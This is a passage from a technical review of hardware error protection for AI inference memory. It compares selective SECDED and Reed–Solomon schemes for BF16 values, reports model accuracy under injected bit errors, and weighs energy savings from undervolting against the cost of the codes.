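- The sign and the eight exponent bits have full SECDED protection.
- The code can repair a single error in the two highest fraction bits.
- The five lowest fraction bits have no protection.

The codec, the circuit that calculates and checks this code, is 27.8% smaller than one that protects every bit equally. The team calculated this by synthesis, which converts a circuit description into logic gates and adds up their area without building the chip. The saving matters little for a whole chip, because even the complete codec would take up less than 0.004% of the area of a typical block of arithmetic units.

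The larger potential gain comes from lowering the voltage of the unprotected bits. Each stored word has 136 bits, made up of eight BF16 numbers and 8 check bits. The 40 lowest fraction bits sit in a separate part of the memory that runs at 1.2 volts, while the rest stays at 1.8 volts. Because energy depends on the square of the voltage, the expected saving is

(40 / 136) × (1 − (1.2 / 1.8)²) ≈ 16%

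Mubarik and colleagues report a read-energy saving of about 17% before subtracting the energy of the level shifters, which connect the two voltages. After subtracting it, they report a saving of 6.3 femtojoules per access. They state that the shifters use 16 femtojoules, or 2.1% of the memory block's energy, which would put the block at about 760 femtojoules per access and the net saving below 1%. The 17% may refer to only part of the block's energy, so it is a weak basis for estimating what a chip would save. The split memory also takes about 4% more area.

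The effect on accuracy is much clearer. The team injected errors in software at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷ in the protected bits and 10⁻³ in the unprotected ones.

| Model and measure | Reference | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, perplexity | 5.366 | 5.362 |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 5.442 | 5.443 |
| ViT-L/16, accuracy | 80.30% | 80.35% |
| ResNet-50, accuracy | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| Whisper-small, wrong words | 17.39% | 17.48% |
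| SD3.5-Medium, similarity to the error-free image | About 33 dB | 29.83 dB |

Only the image generator changed noticeably. It tolerated at most four unprotected bits in the earlier tests, and this design leaves five unprotected. Llama-3 8B still performed well, with a perplexity of 5.368, when the team raised the error rates to 10⁻⁶ and 1%.

When the fraction bits have weaker protection, two errors in the sign and exponent bits can produce the same pattern of failed checks as one error in a fraction bit. The decoder then changes the wrong bit and leaves both serious errors in place. This is very rare as long as the important bits stay at full voltage, but a permanently faulty cell among them would make it more likely. An extra check bit would solve the problem.

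The design applies only to values that the network computes, such as activations and running sums. Weights keep full protection because a lasting error in a weight affects every later calculation. Mubarik and colleagues note that the low bits of weights also tolerate errors, and suggest a similar scheme for weights as future work. The scheme also doesn't work for values stored in 8-bit or 4-bit floating point, which have too few fraction bits to leave any unprotected.

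### Longer codes for high-bandwidth memory

Two studies from 2025 examine how many errors in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a language model can tolerate. They aim to reduce cost instead of voltage. HBM costs 5 to 10 times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, partly because manufacturers must meet strict reliability limits. A system that repaired more errors could use cheaper chips. The studies' results also apply to undervolted memory if its errors follow a similar pattern.

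Both designs use Reed–Solomon codes, which group bits into symbols, such as bytes, and repair a whole symbol regardless of how many of its bits are wrong. A code with r check symbols can repair T errors in unknown places and E errors in known places as long as

2T + E ≤ r

An error in a known place therefore uses up half as much of the code's capacity.

A code with the same share of check symbols also tolerates a higher BER when its blocks are longer. The error rate varies a lot between short blocks but is nearly always close to the average in long ones, so fewer long blocks have more errors than the code can correct. In *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier*, Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues (2025) calculated that going from 32 bytes to 2 KB raises the tolerable BER by more than five orders of magnitude.

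The drawback is that reading a small piece of data may require reading the whole block. The July design therefore adds a 2-byte checksum to each 32-byte piece and reads the full block only if the checksum fails. At a BER of 0.1%, the checksum fails for about 24% of pieces.

In a simulation of the language model DeepSeek R1, the system generated 18.51 tokens per second on error-free memory and 14.51 (78%) at a BER of 0.1%. This assumed 2 KB blocks, with 1% of memory accesses going to scattered addresses. When 10% of accesses were scattered, speed at the same BER was 7.31 tokens per second with 2 KB blocks and 13.64 with 64-byte blocks.

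Xie and colleagues also tested which bits need protection. They flipped 0.1% of the bits in one part of the BF16 numbers in three language models and measured accuracy on PIQA and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The table shows the lowest result among the three models as a share of normal accuracy.

| Part with errors | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 61.7% | 38.1% |
| Sign | 97.3% | 84.2% |
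| Fraction | 96.8% | 94.0% |

PIQA questions have two answer choices and MMLU questions have four, so the scores with exponent errors are probably close to guessing. Protecting only the exponent is not quite enough, because sign errors still lower MMLU accuracy by up to 16% of its normal value. The figures in the study's summary for this BER, at least 97% on PIQA and 94% on MMLU, match the results for errors in the fraction alone.

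*Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, December 2025) uses two codes. The first adds 4 check bytes to each 32-byte piece and repairs up to two wrong bytes. If more bytes are wrong, it marks the whole piece as lost. The second code covers 2 KB and restores the pieces marked as lost. At a BER of 0.01% (10⁻⁴), only about one piece in 270,000 needs the second code. A burst of errors within one piece counts as a single loss, so the design also copes with some clustering, although the tests flipped every bit independently.

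The table shows simulated speed for LLaMA-3.1-8B in tokens per second. A design counted as usable if at most one token in a billion involved an error the code could not repair.

| Design | No errors | BER of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Codes built into current HBM | 139.3 | Not usable |
| Two-level code, all bits protected | 110.1 | 109.8 |

The built-in codes become unusable at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁶. The two-level code is slower even without errors because its check bytes take up 21% of the traffic between memory and processor.

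Protecting only half of each number's bits, mainly the exponent, raised the error-free speed to 122.8 tokens per second. With this protection, PIQA accuracy was 98.4% of normal at a BER of 0.001% (10⁻⁵) and 95.3% at 0.1%. The loss on MMLU would probably be larger, since sign errors lowered MMLU accuracy more than PIQA accuracy in the July study.

### Is the protection worth its energy?

The accuracy figures for these designs come from errors injected in software, and nobody has measured the energy saving on a working chip. The table shows what the overhead and energy figures are based on.

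| Study | Basis of the cost and energy figures |
|---|---|
| Reagen and colleagues (Minerva) | Simulation, within 12% of the power calculated from a full chip layout |
| Koppula and colleagues (zeroing) | Design of a small circuit in the memory controller |
| Ko and colleagues | Synthesized circuits and a simulated graphics processor |
| Mubarik and colleagues | Synthesized codec and a modelled memory block |
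| Xie and colleagues, July | Formulas and simulated memory traffic |
| Xie and colleagues, December | Synthesized controller and simulated memory traffic |

Protection methods that add no check bits have the least overhead. Zeroing impossible values takes one clock cycle per access and negligible hardware. RangeGuard reuses existing check bits and slowed the simulated processor by 0.008%.

In SRAM, ordinary error-correcting codes use up much of the energy saved by lowering the voltage. Mubarik and colleagues estimate that accepting a BER of 0.01% reduces the energy of SRAM cells by about 20% compared with the minimum safe voltage. SECDED could repair nearly all errors at that rate, but the chip would have to read 12.5% more bits, which would cut the saving to about 10%. According to Stutz and colleagues, retraining with a cap on the weights allows a saving of about 20% without check bits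 but reduces accuracy somewhat.

Minerva reports a much larger gain. Detecting and masking faults cut the accelerator's total power by a further factor of 2.7 on average over five data sets. But this saving is measured from the rated voltage, and the simulated SRAM already used about half as much power at 0.7 volts, where faults were still extremely rare. Reagen and colleagues argue that a real chip could not safely run so close to its limit without protection, because temperature, voltage noise and ageing all add faults. On that view, the main benefit of masking is that it lets a chip use the guardband.

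In HBM, strong protection may use more energy than undervolting saves. In the memory that Nabavi Larimi and colleagues measured, lowering the voltage from 0.98 volts, where there were no errors, to 0.90 volts saves only about 17%. The two-level code would move about 27% more bytes for the same data, and its controller uses another 4.9 picojoules per byte. Protecting only half the bits reduces the extra traffic to about 13%, which would cancel most of the saving even before counting the controller's energy. A lower voltage would save more, but the error rate rises steeply.
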